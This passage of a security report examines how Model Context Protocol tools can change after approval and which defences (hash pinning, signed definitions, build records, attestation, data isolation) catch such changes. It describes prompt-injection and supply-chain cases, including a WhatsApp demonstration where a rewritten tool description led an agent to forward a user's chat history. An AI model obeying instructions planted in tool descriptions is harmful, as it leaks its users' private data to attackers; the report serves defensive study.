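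The assistant receives a changed definition whenever it requests the server's tool list again. An MCP server can also send a message announcing that its list has changed. But *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, a July 2026 study of hidden text in tool definitions, points out that the protocol doesn't require the client to ask the user for consent again. The user may therefore never learn of a change, even if the server announces it.

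Code on a remote server is much harder to check. The operator can replace it without changing the address, the certificate or the definitions, so a customer can check only the tool's answers, which may not reveal the change. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *ProbeID* that a tool can return the same answers as before while sending the user's messages to somebody else. A harmless tool can also become malicious through a series of changes that are each too small to raise an alarm. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes this kind of gradual drift.

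A tool can change owners and still pass the identity check. If the hotel-search company closes and somebody else buys its web address, the buyer can get a valid certificate for it. Ana's assistant will correctly verify that it has reached the owner of that address, and will send the new owner her travel dates.

### A harmless description, until the second launch

Security researchers call it a rug pull when a server turns malicious after gaining approval. Invariant Labs, the company behind the GitHub demonstration, showed one in April 2025, in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited*. The user's agent was connected to a genuine WhatsApp tool server and to an attacker's server that offered a random fact of the day. When the user installed the attacker's server, the tool's description mentioned only the daily fact.

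The second time the server started, it supplied a different tool description, with instructions for the model to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to another phone number and include the user's earlier conversations. The agent followed them, sending the chat history through the user's own WhatsApp account.

The agent didn't have to call the fact tool, because a model reads all its tool definitions before choosing one. For the same reason, a sandbox around the attacker's server wouldn't have helped. The user had to confirm the outgoing message, but the confirmation box showed an unfamiliar number and the word "Hi", with the stolen text out of view to the right. Some MCP clients displayed tool descriptions at installation, but Invariant Labs found they didn't notify users of later changes.

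Stronger authentication would not have stopped this attack. The attacker controlled the fact server at both launches, so the server could have passed the same identity check twice. The WhatsApp server and the user's account were genuine too. Verifying the legal name of the fact server's operator might have discouraged the attacker or helped an investigator, but it would not have changed what the model read.

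### One added line in an email package

Invariant Labs' attack was a demonstration, but in September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it described as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The npm package "postmark-mcp" let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. After 15 clean versions, the package's developer added a line that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address.

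Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the package's first release to 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team, dates the malicious version 1.0.16 to 17 September. The package therefore had only about two days to earn developers' trust, whereas Koi's account suggests a long period. It was gone from npm by 25 September, but copies already on users' machines would have kept working.

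The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that 300 organisations were leaking between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT reports 1,643 downloads in total. None of these figures measures how many people sent real email through the malicious versions.

An agent had little chance of noticing the change. Snyk found that the blind-copy address was the only notable difference between the code of versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18. The tool took the same details as before and correctly reported that it had sent the email. In the code that Snyk published, release 1.0.18 reported its version to agents as 1.0.0.

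A stronger npm login would have made no difference, because the package's own developer published the malicious release. Checking who the developer was would have helped. Postmark said that the package was impersonating it, and that Postmark had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident. A company that accepted Postmark tools only from Postmark would have refused every version, including the harmless ones. But this check would not have caught the malicious line if Postmark's own staff had published the 15 clean versions and one of them had then added it.

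### Cursor's approval of a name

The third 2025 case involved Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. A Cursor project can contain a file that lists the name of each local MCP server and the command that starts it. Programmers often share such files through a code repository. When Cursor first found a server in the file, it asked the user to approve the server.

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), researchers at the security company Check Point, showed in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied a user's approval of a server to the server's name alone. They added a server with a harmless command. After the user approved it, they kept the name but replaced the command with one that gave them remote control of the user's computer. Cursor ran the new command without asking, and did so again each time the user opened the project. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025)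 gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 out of 10.

An attacker needed permission to edit the shared file, or access to the user's machine. A stronger login for the repository could therefore have kept out a stranger with a stolen password, but not a malicious colleague. It also would not have fixed the flaw, because Cursor would still have treated any command under an approved name as approved. Check Point reported the problem on 16 July. Cursor version 1.3, released on 29 July, requires new approval after any edit to a server's entry, even an added space.

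### Genuine publishers in 2026

Several attacks in 2026 reached users through the real accounts and systems of trusted software projects. Most of the targets were general-purpose packages rather than tool servers, but a tool server written in JavaScript may depend on many such packages.

In May, attackers released malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a popular collection of web-development libraries. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the attackers never stole the maintainers' npm credentials. TanStack's own release system published the packages with valid signed evidence of their origin, so any check of the publisher's identity would have passed.

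In June, an attacker republished 143 packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. SafeDep's *Mastra npm Scope Takeover* explains that the releases came through the account of a former contributor whose access nobody had revoked. The attacker did not change Mastra's own code but made each package depend on a new one, "easy-day-js", which imitated a well-known date library. A clean version of easy-day-js had appeared on 16 June. The attacker published a malicious version minutes before republishing the Mastra packages, so someone who had reviewed easy-day-js the previous day would have found nothing wrong. A stronger login might have helped if the contributor's account had been stolen, but revoking the old access would have blocked these releases either way.

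A self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud then compromised more than 440 npm packages in August. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026) reports that five infected code repositories were still online five days later, and that one contained the source code of a public MCP server. The infected files in that repository were settings for programmers' AI tools, so the immediate danger was to developers who opened it, including anyone working on the server.

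### How often tools change

Malicious changes are only a small part of the problem for an administrator who has to keep approvals up to date. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the definitions of 6,436 tools through their packages' release histories. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) and *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed entries in the official MCP registry, a public list of servers. Chen and colleagues called real tools repeatedly and compared the outputs.

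| Study | What it followed | Sample | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Tool definitions, from first release to latest | 515 servers, 9,273 versions | 32.5% of the initial tools modified, 22.1% withdrawn |
| Kraishan | Registry entries, from version to version | 8,900 servers with more than one version | 51.1% changed their description, packages or address |
| Bharti | Registry entries, over 89 days | 19,099 servers | 11.9% changed within 30 days; 3.3% changed their description |
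| Chen and colleagues | Answers from tools, over 11 weeks | 59 tools on 16 servers | 7 tools answered differently under the same version number |

The Liu figures come closest to measuring what an agent reads. If an administrator had approved the first release of every package and never reviewed them again, the approval would now be out of date for more than half of the original tools. However, the figures cover the whole life of each package, so they don't give a monthly rate, and many of the modifications were only rewordings.

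Kraishan's 51.1% looks much higher than Bharti's results, mainly because it leaves out servers with a single version. The 4,547 servers that changed are 21% of all 21,643 in Kraishan's data, and Bharti found that about a quarter of entries changed at some point in the 89 days. Most servers are therefore fairly stable, but the most active 5% in Bharti's data produced 61% of the changes.

Neither registry study could have detected the WhatsApp attack, because registry entries don't contain tool definitions. The description Bharti tracked summarizes the whole server in at most 100 characters. Kraishan found 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same name, and judged that most of these moves were surely routine. But neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

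The Chen sample is small, and with tools from only 16 servers the true share could easily be half or double the 12% observed. The sample is still useful because the team had fixed the version of every server. Three of the seven tools changed after a reinstallation of the same version, possibly because reinstalling can bring in newer versions of other packages that the tool depends on. A different answer isn't necessarily a bad one, since a timetable tool, for example, should answer differently when the timetable changes.

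### Why a company can't simply ban updates

Most changes to a tool are probably repairs and improvements, so a company that approved one version and refused all later ones would keep that version's faults.

Kim and Kang give two examples of servers whose behaviour changed while the relevant tool definition stayed the same. An older version of MCP's reference server for Git, a system for tracking changes to code, could misread part of a request as a command option and create a file that nobody had asked for. A December 2025 release rejects the same request. DBHub, a server for databases, let an agent alter data in read-only mode until a later version fixed this. An administrator who compared only definitions would have seen no reason to update either server.

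A customer can't freeze a remote server. The NSA observes that such a server may receive continual small improvements in the background, often without anyone's approval or users' knowledge. An approved service could later start using sensitive data without triggering a review. Yet the agency also tells organisations to track and patch vulnerabilities in MCP software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want third-party components kept up to date, but recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions. Each update makes that list out of date until somebody checks the new version.

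Reviewing every change would take a lot of work. At the rate Bharti measured, a company with 100 approved servers would see about 12 changed registry entries in a month, before counting changes to definitions or code.

Well-meant changes can also do harm. Liu and colleagues tested AI models on tasks using tools whose definitions they had altered to imitate ordinary updates, and GPT-5.4's score fell by 13.7%. A change can be worse if it happens after an agent writes a call but before the server carries it out. GitHub's MCP server creates public repositories by default in version 1.3 and private ones in version 1.4. Suppose an agent that wants a private repository reads the version 1.4 definition and correctly leaves the setting out. While the call waits for the user's approval, the company returns to version 1.3 because of an unrelated fault. The server then receives exactly the call the user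 approved, but creates a public repository.

Kim and Kang reproduced this reversal with the real releases, using a recorder in place of GitHub so that they created no repositories. When they replaced version 1.4 with 1.3 on all four copies of a server, every waiting call produced a request for a public repository. No one in this example is malicious, and both versions are genuine GitHub software. Stronger server authentication would help only if it also checked the version and the agent's software refused to send a waiting call to a different version.

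### Lookalike tools

A lookalike tool differs from a tool that changes later because it is malicious from the moment of installation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate one, or a similar name. In February 2026, researchers found a squatting campaign called SANDWORM_MODE. According to Raj (2026), the attackers imitated the names of popular npm packages, including Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Their packages installed a malicious MCP server in programmers' AI assistants. According to Field Effect's *Typosquatting campaign targets npm, CI pipelines, and AI‑driven development* (2026), the campaign used at least 19 packages, which collected cloud credentials and other secrets.

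Authentication helps against an impostor server. If the administrator records the exact web address or publisher of the hotel-search tool, the assistant can refuse a server whose address differs by one letter. The impostor can copy the tool's name, description and input format, but it can't produce a valid certificate for the real address.

But the assistant has to use that record when it chooses a tool. Chen and colleagues tested software that chose tools by their descriptions, in a simulation where eight impostors had copied the description of the right tool. It picked the right one about 11% of the time, the same as guessing among the nine. The NSA warns of a similar weakness in software that looks up tools by name. If an attacker offers a tool with the same name as a legitimate one, an agent may run the attacker's, and many MCP clients cannot specify a tool by a unique identifier.

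Someone also has to know which identity is right. In the Postmark case, the genuine server's code was on GitHub, and npm had no official package to compare with the impostor. A user could have looked for the package in Postmark's documentation, but an agent that searched npm for "Postmark" would have found a package that had the right name and did send email.

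## Can changes in a tool be detected or prevented?

A company that has found the genuine hotel-search tool can record what it approved in March and compare later versions with that record. The record may cover only the tool's description or also its code. The company can also limit the damage a changed tool could do, on the assumption that it will miss some changes.

### Pinning the definition

The simplest record is a hash of the tool definition. Security engineers call this pinning, and the assistant's software could do it as follows:

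1. When the administrator approves the tool, the software writes the whole definition in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and uniform spacing between them.
2. It computes a hash of that text and stores the hash with the approval.
3. Whenever the server sends its tool list again, the software repeats the calculation before the model reads anything.
4. If the hashes differ, the software withholds the tool and shows the administrator the old and new definitions.

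The standard form prevents false alarms when a server sends the same fields in a different order. It must still keep every character of the description, including invisible ones, because a model can read instructions that a person can't see.

A toy hash shows the effect of changing one sentence in a tool's description. The hash starts at zero. For each word, it multiplies the running total by 31, adds the number of letters in the word, and keeps only the last four digits. In March the description reads "Finds hotels in a city. Shows the lowest prices." In June the second sentence becomes "Include the user's calendar."

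| Running total | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| After the first sentence | 8308 | 8308 |
| After one more word | 7553 | 7555 |
| After two | 4146 | 4208 |
| After three | 8532 | 0453 |
| After four | 4498 | 4051 |

The software stored 4498 in March, so it rejects the June definition. This toy check is easy to fool, because "Sends the latest emails" has the same word lengths as the March sentence and so also gives 4498. Real software would use a function such as SHA-256, whose designers intended to make such a match practically impossible to find.

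Pinning would have caught the WhatsApp attack, because the fact server supplied a new description at its second launch. It would have missed the line of code added to the Postmark impostor, because that line did not change the tool's definition. Pinning also doesn't protect against a description that was already malicious when the administrator approved it.

Some defences already pin tool definitions. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a comparison of MCP defences, lists pinning among the functions of MCP-Scan, a scanner that inspects tool descriptions before an agent runs. If a definition changes after the scan, the client has to detect the change itself, but according to *MCP-38*, clients did not alert users to such changes as of March 2026.

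An outsider can also look for changes. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 live servers in July by requesting each tool list twice, usually 30 seconds apart, and comparing the tools' names and hashes of their input formats. The tests found signs of tool poisoning on 47 servers, but that count includes suspicious text in the first list, so it doesn't show how many servers changed. Thirty seconds is also too short to catch a server that changes its tools only at its next launch, and comparing names and input formats could miss a rewritten description. A longer gap would leave fewer servers to compare, because 193 of the 464 servers that Padilla found on 21 July were unreachable three days later.

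### When the assistant reuses an old tool list

Since July 2026, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can state how long a client may reuse the server's tool list and whether several users may share one copy. One purpose of this change was to let clients learn of changes to the list without keeping a connection open.

Suppose the hotel server sends its list at 09:00, allows it to be reused for 24 hours, and changes a description at 10:00. The assistant may not receive the change until the next morning. If the new description contains malicious instructions, the delay does no harm, because the model keeps using the approved text and the software will check the new text before passing it to the model.

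The delay matters more when the code and the description both change. From 10:00, the assistant writes calls using the old definition, but the new code runs them, as in the GitHub example where a call to create a private repository created a public one. A dishonest operator could also set a long reuse period to delay the alarm. But the rule permits reuse without requiring it, so a client can request the list again before it spends money or deletes anything. Even then, the server could change between sending the list and receiving the call.

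### Signed definitions and renewed approval

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed adding signatures and version numbers to tool definitions. Under their Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, the provider signs a definition that includes the tool's version and the permissions it needs. The client checks the signature with the provider's public key, asks the user to approve the tool, and stores the version and a hash. What happens at later checks depends on what the client receives:

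| Definition received | Client's response |
|---|---|
| Invalid signature | Reject the tool |
| Same version, same hash | Continue |
| Same version, different hash | Record possible tampering and ask for approval again |
| Newer version | Ask for approval again |
| Older version | Allow, warn or block, according to policy |

If someone buys the hotel company's web address but not its signing key, the client will reject any new definition the buyer writes. However, the buyer can keep serving the old definition, whose signature is still valid, and change the code that the tool runs.

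A definition can also contain a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests that the tool's service accepts. If the contract changes, the provider has to issue a new version. But the contract describes the form of a request, and the code that handles the request can change while the contract stays the same. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, a user approves a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that may use the internet and change the desktop picture. The provider later alters the code to search the user's documents for financial terms and upload what it finds, but keeps the version number at 1.0. The ETDI check still passes if the definition and the contract are unchanged.

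The proposal also includes a policy engine that checks each access to a resource, which might stop this attack. A rule could deny the wallpaper tool access to the documents folder regardless of its code, provided the tool couldn't bypass the engine.

A provider could also give one customer a different signed definition from the one everyone else gets. Publishing every signed definition in a shared log makes this harder to hide. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes such a log, with expiry dates to stop the reuse of old definitions. Its security analysis assumes the attacker doesn't have the signing key, so it doesn't cover a provider who signs a harmful definition.

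### What signing and screening achieved in tests

Bhatt and colleagues published a demonstration of ETDI but no measurements. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, tested signed definitions along with other defences. They built six workplace tools, added phrases such as "include relevant user context" to the descriptions, and measured how often GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.5 made unsafe calls.

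| Defence | Unsafe calls | Harmless calls blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 36% | 7% | 4.79 s |
| Signed definitions | 29% | 9% | 5.12 s |
| Fixed rules at run time | 27% | 14% | 5.51 s |
| A second model that screens descriptions | 22% | 19% | 5.91 s |
| Full set of defences | 15% | 22% | 6.53 s |

Signing made the smallest difference of the added defences in this table. In a separate test on descriptions that were malicious from the start, it raised the share of attacks blocked from 41.2% to 47.0%. This is a poor measure of how well signing catches later edits, because a malicious first version can carry a valid signature. An exact comparison of hashes should catch any later edit. Jamshidi and colleagues also tested changes made after approval, but did not report separately how well signing worked against them.

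The screening model was more effective, but it blocked many harmless calls. Ordinary descriptions often resemble the attacks. Of the 420 descriptions the team collected from public examples and templates, 24.5% contained wording it considered risky, such as references to the user's context or to automatic execution.

False alarms would be a serious problem if attacks were rare. The full set of defences blocks 74% of attacks and 22% of harmless calls. If one call in 1,000 involved a manipulated tool, 1,000 calls would produce about 220 false alarms and, on average, 0.74 real ones, so roughly one alarm in 300 would be real. Reported task success also fell from 93.5% to 78.4%, but in every row of the paper's comparison this figure is exactly 100% minus the false-alarm rate, so it probably isn't a separate measurement of the work the agents finished.

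### Signed packages and build records

For a tool that runs on the company's own machines, the company can check the code as well as the definition. A careful release works roughly like this:

1. The developer puts the source code in a repository.
2. A build service turns a particular revision of it into a package and signs a record containing the repository, the revision, the build instructions and a hash of the package.
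3. A public log stores the signature, so that the publisher can't quietly issue a special release to one customer.
4. The customer's installer checks the package against the record and the log, and a lock file fixes the exact version and hash of every package the tool depends on.

Several existing systems cover parts of this. Sigstore signs releases and logs the signatures, in-toto records the steps of a build, and The Update Framework helps installers recognise the current release, so an attacker can't pass off an old one as new.

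With these checks in place, someone who steals a developer's npm password and uploads a package from home won't have a record from the project's build service. The lock file also prevents a reinstall from silently pulling in newer dependencies.

But many people install tools without any such checks. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% included instructions to run code straight from a GitHub address without verifying it.

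Build records also can't show that the source code is harmless, and TanStack's malicious packages had valid ones. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) cites the backdoor in XZ, a widely used compression program, as another case in which releases signed by a maintainer contained hidden code. A build record helps an investigator find the revision that introduced such code, but only if the code is in the repository.

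### Lists of approved tools and versions

These checks are needed for the advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, to allow only listed tools and versions, to work, because a version number doesn't reliably identify a tool if the code behind it can vary. The agencies want organisations to verify the listed versions regularly, confirm that outside components come from trusted sources, and keep a registry of them. They also point buyers to guidance on software bills of materials, which list the components inside a program.

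At Ana's company, an entry for the hotel-search tool could contain the publisher's key, the exact version, hashes of the package and the definition, the addresses the tool may contact, and the name of the person who reviewed it. The public MCP registry can supply only part of this. Its entries give the location of a server or package but not the tool definitions, and a listing doesn't show that anyone has reviewed the code. The NSA recommends running servers locally where possible and using the registry service to enrol them for internal use. A company that does this can decide what its own list contains.

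Approving a server should not mean approving every tool it later offers. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a proposed MCP extension, requires the assistant's software to refuse any unlisted tool before sending anything to the server. If the hotel server adds a "read email" tool in June, the assistant can't call it. The software should also keep the new tool's description out of the model's input, because the WhatsApp attack worked without the assistant calling the malicious tool.

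An allow list does little to stop malicious text in a listed tool's description. In tests by Jamshidi and colleagues, it raised the share of poisoned-description attacks blocked from 41.2% to 46.1%.

The company also has to check its list often enough. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer-support agent that relies on permission decisions stored when it started. The agent keeps using those decisions after an attacker takes over an outside scheduling component, so the attacker reaches account-management functions that should have required a new check. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

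### Evidence of what a remote server is running

A customer who uses a remote server never receives its package, and so has to take the operator's word for which version is running. Remote attestation can replace some of that trust with evidence from the server's processor. For the hotel-search server, it could work like this:

1. The operator publishes the source code. A reviewer reads it, compiles it and computes the hash that the running server should produce, called the reference value.
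2. The operator starts the server in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. The processor hashes the initial code and configuration.
3. The assistant sends a random number.
4. The processor signs a report containing the hash, the number and the public key that the server uses for its connections.
5. A verifier checks that the signature comes from a genuine processor, that the number is the one the assistant sent, and that the hash equals the reference value.

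The random number stops the operator from replaying last month's report. The public key ties the report to the connection, so the operator can't forward a report from an approved machine while another machine handles Ana's booking.

If the operator replaces the code and restarts the server, the hash no longer matches at the next check. Comparing definitions can't detect this on a remote server. But *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes such a report as evidence that the system "was launched with the approved software state", and a program can load more code or take instructions from a database after launch. For example, if the approved code sends a copy of each booking to an address stored in a settings table, the operator can change that address without changing the hash. The server might also use another company's AI model to rank the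 hotels, and the report doesn't cover that model unless it runs in an attested environment too.

Somebody also has to produce the reference value. *TrustMee* (2026), which uses the IETF's attestation terms, treats supplying this value and checking the report as separate roles. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can reproduce the software in these environments, observes that auditing and compiling the source takes more expertise than most end users have. Ana's company would therefore probably rely on an outside reviewer, who would have to repeat the work for every release.

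Some proposals use the word "attestation" for something weaker than measuring the running code. AttestMCP, from Maloyan and Namiot, gives a server a signed certificate listing its declared capabilities. A commercial operator gets one by proving control of a web domain, and an open-source developer by proving control of a package account. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that a properly certified server can still serve malicious content.

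### Why passing a test says little about tomorrow

Code that never changes can still behave differently depending on the caller and the date. The hotel server could return correct results to the administrator who tests it and copy passport numbers only when a request comes from a particular company after 1 December. The definition, the package and the attestation report would be the same before and after that date.

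More testing helps only if the misbehaviour can occur during a test. If a server misbehaves at random in one call out of 10,000, an administrator who makes 1,000 test calls has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong:

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905

If it misbehaves only for somebody else, the chance is 100% however many calls the administrator makes.

Aun and colleagues tested whether hidden code could be found before deployment, using 52 signed releases they had written. After they disguised the malicious parts, a scan of the code flagged only one release. A test with three calls and decoy data flagged 28. In some of the releases it missed, the hidden code was inactive at first or ran only when it received particular content.

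*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports a much better result. Its auditing tool found problems in all nine deliberately vulnerable test servers when it ran them. When it only read their code, it found problems in both Python servers but in none of the seven JavaScript servers, which it couldn't parse properly. But anyone could trigger the flaws in these nine servers by probing, and their developers had no reason to hide the flaws from a tester.

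No check at approval can therefore certify how a tool will behave later. It can only reduce what may change without anyone noticing:

| What changes | Pinned definition | Signed definition with versions | Locked package with build record | Remote attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | Detects it | Detects it | Blocks it until an update, if the text is in the package | Detects it if the text is in the measured code |
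| Code in a package | Misses it | Misses it unless the definition includes a hash of the code | Blocks it until the company accepts an update | Detects it if the package runs in an attested server |
| A dependency | Misses it | Misses it | Blocks it if the lock file covers it | Detects it if the dependency is in the measured code |
| Code on a remote server | Misses it | Misses it unless the definition or contract changes | Does not apply | Detects it at the next check |
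| Data or AI model behind the tool | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it |
| Owner of the web address | Misses it | Detects it if the new owner lacks the key and issues a new definition | Does not apply | Misses it if the code stays the same |
| Treatment of one chosen caller, by unchanged code | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

### Limiting what a changed tool can reach

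A company can restrict a tool's access without knowing whether the tool is malicious, and it can also monitor what the tool does. The NSA recommends logging the parameters of every call, the identities involved and, where feasible, hashes of the results. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest automatically reducing an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly.

A filter on outgoing connections would stop a tool from sending data to an unknown server, but some theft goes through servers the tool needs to reach. The Postmark impostor added its blind copy to emails it sent through Postmark, so a filter that allowed connections to Postmark would have let the copies through. The company would have needed a filter that checked the recipients.

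Aun and colleagues studied this weakness with a tool that reads text from scanned documents. The tool legitimately sends an invoice to an outside text-recognition service, but a hidden routine keeps a salary sheet from an earlier call and adds it to the request. The team ran the tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that controls which files, programs and addresses a tool may use. Its stronger configurations blocked every direct transfer to an unlisted address, but the salary sheet leaked in every trial under all seven configurations.

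Their own defence, germline execution, controls which data each running copy of a tool can see. It starts the tool in a clean process that never receives user data. For each call, it makes temporary copies of that process and gives each copy only the documents its destination may receive. The copy that contacts the text-recognition service gets the invoice but not the salary sheet. The software then discards the copies, so hidden code can't carry anything into the next call.

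The team tested this and weaker arrangements on 51 attacks, three times each:

| Protection | Runs in which protected data leaked |
|---|---|
| Signature and pinned publisher key | 114 of 153 (74.5%) |
| Limits on files and addresses, with labels on tool replies | 51 of 153 (33.3%) |
| The same labels, limits and a new process for each call | 15 of 153 (9.8%) |
| Germline execution | 0 of 153 |

The researchers wrote the attacks themselves, so the percentages don't measure how common such attacks are or how often they would succeed elsewhere. The team also supported the zero with a proof that data can't reach a forbidden destination if their assumptions about the isolation hold. The overhead was small. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and one that needed three took 97. A typical task with a language model took 2.04 seconds, compared with 1.81 to 1.97 under the other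 arrangements.

The company has to label its documents correctly and decide which destinations may receive each one. The method doesn't stop a tool from misusing a permission it needs, for example by cancelling Ana's flight. It also can't copy a remote server's process. If a remote tool keeps data between calls, the software has to treat each reply as if it might contain anything the tool has seen. With a harmless remote tool, this rule blocked three public posts, while ordinary labels blocked one.

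Maloyan and Namiot measured a broader restriction, which limits how data from one tool server can affect calls to another. They put one malicious server among several and varied the rule:

| Data passing between servers | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed freely | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user approves | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP combines this isolation with its certificates, authenticated messages and labels for requests that come from servers. Across 847 attack scenarios with older models such as GPT-4o, it reduced the attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. It added 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 once the client had stored the certificate. None of the four attack categories covered tools that change after approval, so the result is weak evidence that certificates help with that problem.

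The figures are also hard to reconcile. AttestMCP is supposed to ask the user by default before data passes between servers, but attacks between servers succeed 8.7% of the time, the same rate as when no data may pass. If the tests used that stricter rule, the improvement may have come with about a third of the tasks failing.

### The price of asking again

Pinning and signing both create approval requests whenever a tool changes. For the company with 100 servers and about 12 changed registry entries a month, asking each of 500 employees to approve every change would mean about 6,000 prompts a month. If one administrator spent an hour reviewing each change for everyone, the work would take about a day and a half a month. Central review is cheaper and probably more careful, but people who install tools for their own use don't have an administrator.

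Maloyan and Namiot assumed in their tests that users read each prompt carefully, but they warn that people may get into the habit of clicking "Allow". Bhatt and colleagues list designing the re-approval process among the main difficulties of ETDI. Their procedure requires users to approve every new version, so a corrected spelling mistake produces the same request as a new permission to read email.

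Waiting for approval can also leave a known security hole open. A company can keep the old version of a local tool running with less access while someone reviews the fix, but with a remote server it can usually only accept the new version or stop using the service.

A company could save effort by automatically accepting a release if the tool's definition, publisher, permissions and destinations are unchanged, and reviewing only the rest. This may be reasonable for a flight timetable tool that receives no private data, but it would be a poor rule for an email tool, because the Postmark impostor's malicious release would have met all four conditions. For a tool like that, someone should compare the code of each release with the previous one.

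## Who could require agent authentication, and what would the rule say?

A company that gives each agent its own key and checks each release of its email tool against the previous one does so largely by choice. As of December 2026, most official documents about agent identity are advice. Some binding rules cover agents, but they apply to particular industries or buyers, and most were written before agents existed.

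### What the official guidance can compel

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published guidance with more than 100 recommendations, one of which is to give each agent a secure, verifiable identity. Companies are not legally required to follow it. *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, says the guidance may still influence regulators and industry standards, and that companies may want to consider it when they manage risk through contracts. The NSA's paper on MCP is also only advice. After a breach, a court or regulator deciding whether a company took reasonable care can look to documents like these for a description of what that involves.

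NIST's concept paper is further from being a rule, because much of it consists of questions. NIST took comments until 2 April 2026 and received more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). It has since published a summary of them. In its August post, based partly on these comments, NIST reports that companies and identity vendors agree that each agent needs its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it.

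The next step would be a demonstration. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, would build a working example in its laboratory from commercial products and publish a guide to copying it. In October NIST followed the August post with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). But the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still calls the project "potential" and invites comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, which the page uses where the concept paper used AI.)

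The finished guide would not be binding, and it would leave out some of the hardest cases. Booth and colleagues limit the first project to agents inside organisations, which have more control over both the agents and the systems they use. The guide could help with Ana's expense claim, but not with a stranger's agent on a hotel's website.

NIST's guidelines on protecting tokens are further along, and NIST (2026) announced the final version on 15 September. They too are recommendations. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes their advice to agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens.

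Industry hasn't mainly been asking for mandatory rules. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which covers replies to a separate NIST request about agent security, highlights government roles in offering implementation guidance, helping companies share information and promoting standards. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy and Cloudflare among the companies that want agents to have unique, verifiable credentials. Some of these companies would gain customers from a requirement, since Okta sells identity software and GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a domain-based naming service for agents.

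### Binding rules that already reach some agents

US federal information-security law already requires federal agencies to follow NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, and a programme called FedRAMP extends the requirement to many cloud companies that sell to them. One control, which applies even to low-risk systems, requires an organisation to identify each user uniquely and to link that identity to "processes acting on behalf of those users". An agent that reads files for a federal employee is such a process, so an agency whose logs show only a shared agent account is arguably breaking the rule now.

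A second control in the catalogue requires services to authenticate each other before they communicate. NIST leaves it out of its standard baselines, so an agency has to choose to add it. Agencies also have no common way to comply. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government has no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity.

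US hospitals and insurers must verify that a "person or entity" seeking access to electronic patient records is who it claims to be. That wording seems broad enough to include a company whose agent requests a record, but the rule doesn't require the hospital to tell the company's agents apart.

European payment law is the closest existing model for requiring software to identify itself. A company whose app reads people's bank accounts or starts payments for them needs approval from a national regulator, and must identify itself to each bank with a certificate from a supervised issuer. If Ana's assistant connected directly to her bank in the EU, its provider would need such a certificate or a partner that had one. The certificate identifies the company but not the agent that made the request.

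The EU's two broader technology laws deal less directly with callers. The cybersecurity article of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use or output by exploiting weaknesses. This requirement would cover an agent that ranks job applicants but probably not one that books flights. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties. The Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant because, from December 2027, it will require makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to protect them from unauthorised access by suitable means, such as authentication, in proportion to the risk. It could cover a commercial tool server that customers install, but it would not cover free software that a hobbyist publishes outside any business.

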